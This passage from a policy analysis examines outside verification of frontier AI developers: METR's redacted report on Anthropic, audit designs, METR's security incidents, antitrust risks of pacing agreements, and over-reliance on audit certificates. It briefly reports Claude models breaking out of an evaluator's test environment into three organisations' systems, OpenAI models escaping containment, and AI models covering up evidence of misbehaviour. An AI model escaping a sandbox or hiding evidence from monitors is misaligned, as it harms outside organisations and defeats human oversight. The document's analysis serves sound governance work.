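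The exchange with the House of Commons shows a possible compromise. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered White the same day, also under the title *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December, and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

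Byrne is right that a reason not to publish information is a weaker reason not to disclose it confidentially. Members of Parliament may not be able to repeat METR's analysis, but they could judge whether a redaction hides a research method or merely an embarrassing fact. Anthropic could fairly reply that other countries' legislatures would soon ask for the same thing, and that each new reader adds some risk of a leak.

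The demand for seats is separate from the demand for publication, and the argument for secrecy applies mostly to publication. A consumer group could help decide which harms an audit covers, or how to handle evaluators' conflicts of interest, without seeing any questions about pathogens. The European think tank interface favours protecting commercially sensitive details so that more outside evaluation can take place. Conclusions are also easier to publish than evidence. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. But those readers were taking METR's word for most of it, so the questions about its funding and friendships matter more.

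The published designs offer civil society less than either position might suggest.

| Design | How civil society could take part | What outsiders would learn |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | A company may hire a nonprofit evaluator | The auditor reports to a board committee, and the public has no right to the report |
| FRONTIER Act | Nonprofits could apply to be verifiers, and outside experts may advise officials | A redacted copy of each regular report |
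| Anthropic, June | The government could authorise nonprofit testers | Results go to the tester and the government |
| OpenAI blueprint | A developer may hire a nonprofit auditor | Policymakers receive regular information |
| Hassabis's standards body | Public members could join the board, as they do at FINRA | The companies have not agreed on rules |
| Amodei, November | Nonprofits such as METR could be embedded evaluators | Companies would disclose serious incidents |

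In most of these designs, nonprofits serve as examiners chosen by a company or the government, not as representatives of the people at risk. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal comes closer to representation, since civil society would advise the managers of its pooled fund. So does the EU's AI Act, which set up a forum that must include civil society. The forum can advise the European Commission on how to apply the law, but it has no power to inspect a company's records.

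## Risks that verification itself creates

The most obvious danger of verification is that secrets could leak, and each new reader of a developer's evidence adds to that risk. Members of Parliament, for example, have asked to read evidence that Anthropic has so far shown only to METR. Companies that check each other may also break competition law, whoever runs the checks gains a lot of power, and the public may trust models that it shouldn't.

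### Leaks and break-ins

An evaluator may hold secrets from several developers, which makes it a target for theft. METR sorts its data by sensitivity into four levels. The first covers published material, and the second covers public models. The third covers unreleased models, models with their safeguards switched off, and reasoning that developers hide from customers. The fourth covers trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models and when it plans to release them.

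In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let software use a developer's models, and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks. The key worked only for public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests are so large and because the developer gave it free usage, so there was no bill to alert it. It then replaced its credentials, told the developer, and had outside consultants confirm that the attackers had taken nothing else.

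In May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

Around the same time, an independent researcher reported a flaw that could have let outsiders read unpublished test data. The affected database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some output from sensitive models had ended up there by accident. METR believes the attackers never found the flaw. As far as METR knows, nobody took anything from the upper two levels in either incident.

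METR called both incidents near misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and expanded its monitoring. Disclosing this was good practice, though several AI companies saw the post before it was published and METR made minor wording changes after hearing from them.

A developer could reasonably conclude that its most valuable secrets would be unsafe with a nonprofit. METR's near misses came from ordinary criminals, and a foreign intelligence service would be far more capable. The best reply is that an evaluator can often examine evidence without taking it away. At Anthropic, METR's staff use the company's equipment. Brundage and his co-authors propose showing the most sensitive documents to a few auditors on the company's premises. Trusted hardware can also run a test without revealing the model to the tester. For data it does hold,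 METR's rules are to isolate its networks, give each person as little access as possible, put barriers around sensitive information and watch for intruders.

If everything stays on the company's machines, the company could see what the evaluator has been reading. An evaluator that suspects a cover-up may not want to reveal its suspicions so early.

#### When the test does the damage

Evaluators can also harm people who have nothing to do with the agreement. Three of the intrusions that Anthropic has reported began in an outside evaluator's test environment. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet, getting into the live systems of three organisations in total. Anthropic at first contacted two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

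The evaluator was Irregular, a security company that works for several developers. Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a few of its customers were involved, but said it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems or data. It wants the field to agree on standards for internet access during tests.

OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, so the risk of escape during testing is a weak reason to keep outsiders away from dangerous models. It is a better reason to hold evaluators to the same containment rules as developers. Otherwise, a law that requires more testing for hacking ability will create more chances for an accident.

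### Competition law

Rival companies that agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the most blatant restraints, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

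Under US antitrust law, safety does not easily justify limiting competition. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that the society's ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly built structures. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not argue that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to pace development would be making a rather similar argument.

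Verification may make antitrust enforcers more suspicious of a pacing agreement. Cartels often fall apart because members cheat in secret, so a cartel that could inspect its members would last longer. A pacing agreement also needs inspection to prevent secret cheating.

Suppose five developers send their training records to a neutral checker, who announces only whether each one stayed within the agreed limit. This removes much of the concern about sharing information, because no company learns a rival's costs or release dates. But the five have still agreed to hold back their products, whatever method of checking they use.

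#### The first lawsuit

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

The case relies on executives' public statements. Amodei's September essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal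 risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They want triple damages and an injunction.

The plaintiffs do not argue that the safety concerns are fake, nor do they object to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. The weak point in their case seems to be proving that there was an agreement. Several executives praised the same essay, but that is not obviously an agreement, especially when none of them promised a particular limit. A formal pact with thresholds and inspectors would be much easier to prove.

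#### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". An agreement is exempt if the companies can show that it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. If they can't, the European Commission can fine each company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

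The Commission has already punished rivals for holding back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. AI companies could argue that the carmakers agreed to do less for the public, whereas a pacing agreement would make products safer. This difference is real, but the companies would have to prove that it applies to their agreement. Regulators may also be sceptical, judging by Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

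#### Guidance, or an exemption?

American companies have less official guidance on cooperating with competitors than they did a few years ago. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US competition law, withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in late 2024. The agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines on 23 February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). In November, competition experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

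Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives examples of how uncertainty about antitrust law limits collaboration between AI developers. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's outputs, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a safety evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out together in 2025, which covered only released models. Legal doubts may have kept them from going further, or they may have used the law as an excuse not to show a competitor their unreleased models.

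A bill introduced on 23 July by two senators and two representatives, one from each party in both cases, would offer a safe harbour. Companies could share information, help each other and even coordinate delays in developing or releasing models, in order to deal with listed risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers. The protection has conditions:

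- A company has to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk.
- It needs internal controls to stop staff from using the shared information for other purposes.
- It must notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay begins.
- The department can still ask a court to stop the conduct if it would probably make the risks worse.

The second half of the first condition could be hard to meet. A company that delays a model for safety may also save money or protect sales of its current product, and a plaintiff would surely say so. The Just Security essay, written by people from an institute that advised the bill's sponsors, supports the bill. It argues that guidance alone would be too weak because it cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

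Most of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an antitrust exemption. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letters often take months, which matters little for a permanent verification body but a lot in an emergency. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed that the antitrust agencies issue guidance committing them to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

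A broad antitrust exemption faces political opposition. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

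Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods or hire the same auditor. A joint limit on development is riskier, because the subscribers' lawsuit could go ahead whatever the agencies said. The simplest solution is for a government to set the limit, since companies that obey a law have not conspired. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, but on the grounds that the major developers have shown they lack the incentives to keep AI safe themselves. Until such a law exists, competition law gives companies a reason to keep their promises separate and vague, which makes those promises harder to verify.

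### One system, one target

A single verification body would make companies' results easier to compare, but all checking would then depend on that body being able to work. During METR's response to the May attack, its staff temporarily could not reach sensitive data. If METR had been the world's only verifier, much of the checking would have stopped. A mistake in the common test would also affect every company at once. AI models may also threaten the system, as they have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore wants developers to treat their monitoring tools as critical to security.

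Having several verifiers is not automatically safer than having one. Suppose there are five developers, and each verifier has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in any year.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach a year | What a typical breach exposes |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier for all five developers | 2% | All five developers' secrets |
| Five verifiers, each covering all five | about 10% | All five developers' secrets |
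| Five verifiers, each covering one | about 10% | One developer's secrets |

The second arrangement is the best at catching mistakes because five teams examine every company, but it is also the worst for leaks. The third limits the damage from any one leak, but no company gets a second opinion. OpenAI's arrangement with four evaluators falls in between.

Using several independent checks still makes sense because they can fail for different reasons, as can the layers of evidence in Baker and colleagues' scheme. A government that controls one evaluator would also find it harder to hide a violation if other evaluators could contradict that one.

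#### Surveillance and control

A government that can see what every large data centre is doing could use that knowledge for other purposes, such as finding foreign companies' secrets or putting pressure on a developer that had criticised it. The US government has already used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, without a published standard for when it would do so. There would be an even stronger incentive to take control of an international body that could halt training.

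Monitoring may not stay limited to the very few organisations its defenders say it would cover, because developers keep getting more out of each chip. Baker and colleagues' scheme for RAND leaves out anyone with fewer than thousands of high-end chips. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 of the chips in the earlier examples. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the same capability will take about 900 chips after two years and 25 after four. A government determined to keep that capability out of private hands would soon be inspecting universities and small companies.

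Baker and colleagues would stop trying to restrict the capability at that point, since they want only to gain time to prepare. A government that had just suffered an attack might be less willing to stop. Legislators could write the limits in from the start, with an expiry date and a ban on using the data for anything else. The Oxford design also helps, because its cryptography would let each country learn only whether the other had followed the rules. Cryptography offers much less protection against a government that openly misuses the power to shut down a data centre.

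#### Do the biggest companies benefit?

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

It is reasonable to suspect that shared verification favors large companies. An evaluation that costs $10 million takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but 20 percent of the revenue of one earning $50 million. Large companies also have more people to send to the meetings where standards are written. The Frontier Model Forum has no startup members, and SpaceX's AI business is not a member either.

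Most of the proposed rules address the concern about cost by exempting small developers, and the FRONTIER Act applies its heaviest duties only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. A limit on capability would also restrain the leading companies first, while smaller ones caught up. But the smaller companies could not then overtake them, even if a startup had a better method. If the leading companies also decided when to raise the limit, they could wait until they were ready themselves. It would be safer for a government or a mixed board to decide, though lobbying could influence either.

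### Trusting a certificate too much

Bad verification could be worse than none if it stops people from looking further. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and approved its accounts year after year, but Enron also paid it consulting fees that compromised its independence. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and said that nobody should rely on the audit reports for those years. The main credit rating agencies still rated its debt as a sound investment until four days before it went bankrupt. Their analysts could have asked harder questions, but they relied on the audited accounts.

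Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron as a warning about who pays the auditor, but AI audits could just as easily repeat the mistake of the credit rating agencies, whose wrong ratings misled the many investors who relied on them. An insurer, a hospital or a foreign regulator could see that a model had passed an approved audit and cancel its own tests. If the audit was wrong, they would all misjudge the model's safety.

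Even an accurate certificate can go out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) published an account of how it protects confidential information, including security tests and audits at least once a year, and noted that the description was accurate as of that date. Its key was stolen the next month. METR's earlier controls had also contributed to a SOC 2 Type I security certification, which covers whether an organisation has suitable controls on a particular day. Few people outside the security business would know how this differs from a Type II report, which tests whether the controls work over a period of months.

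AI systems change faster than most things that people certify. If a developer has a 10 percent chance each week of making a change that matters, the chance that a certificate still describes the system after six months, the longest gap between regular reports under the FRONTIER Act, is

$$0.9^{26}\approx 6\ \text{percent}$$

A certificate could instead apply to one exact version and lapse when the developer changes anything. It would accurately reflect what was audited, but the repeated audits would be expensive and might discourage developers from fixing small faults. Requiring a new audit only after substantial changes would be cheaper, but someone would have to decide which changes are substantial.

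The amount of evidence that comes with a certificate also matters. In March 2001, before Enron collapsed, the journalist Bethany McLean wrote in *Fortune* that it was hard to tell from the company's filings how it made its money. The accounts were misleading, but they contained enough for a sceptic to notice that something was odd. Most of the evidence in METR's report on Anthropic was redacted, but the report still contained enough for a parliamentary committee to ask for the rest. A notice saying only that a model had passed would have given the committee much less to ask about.
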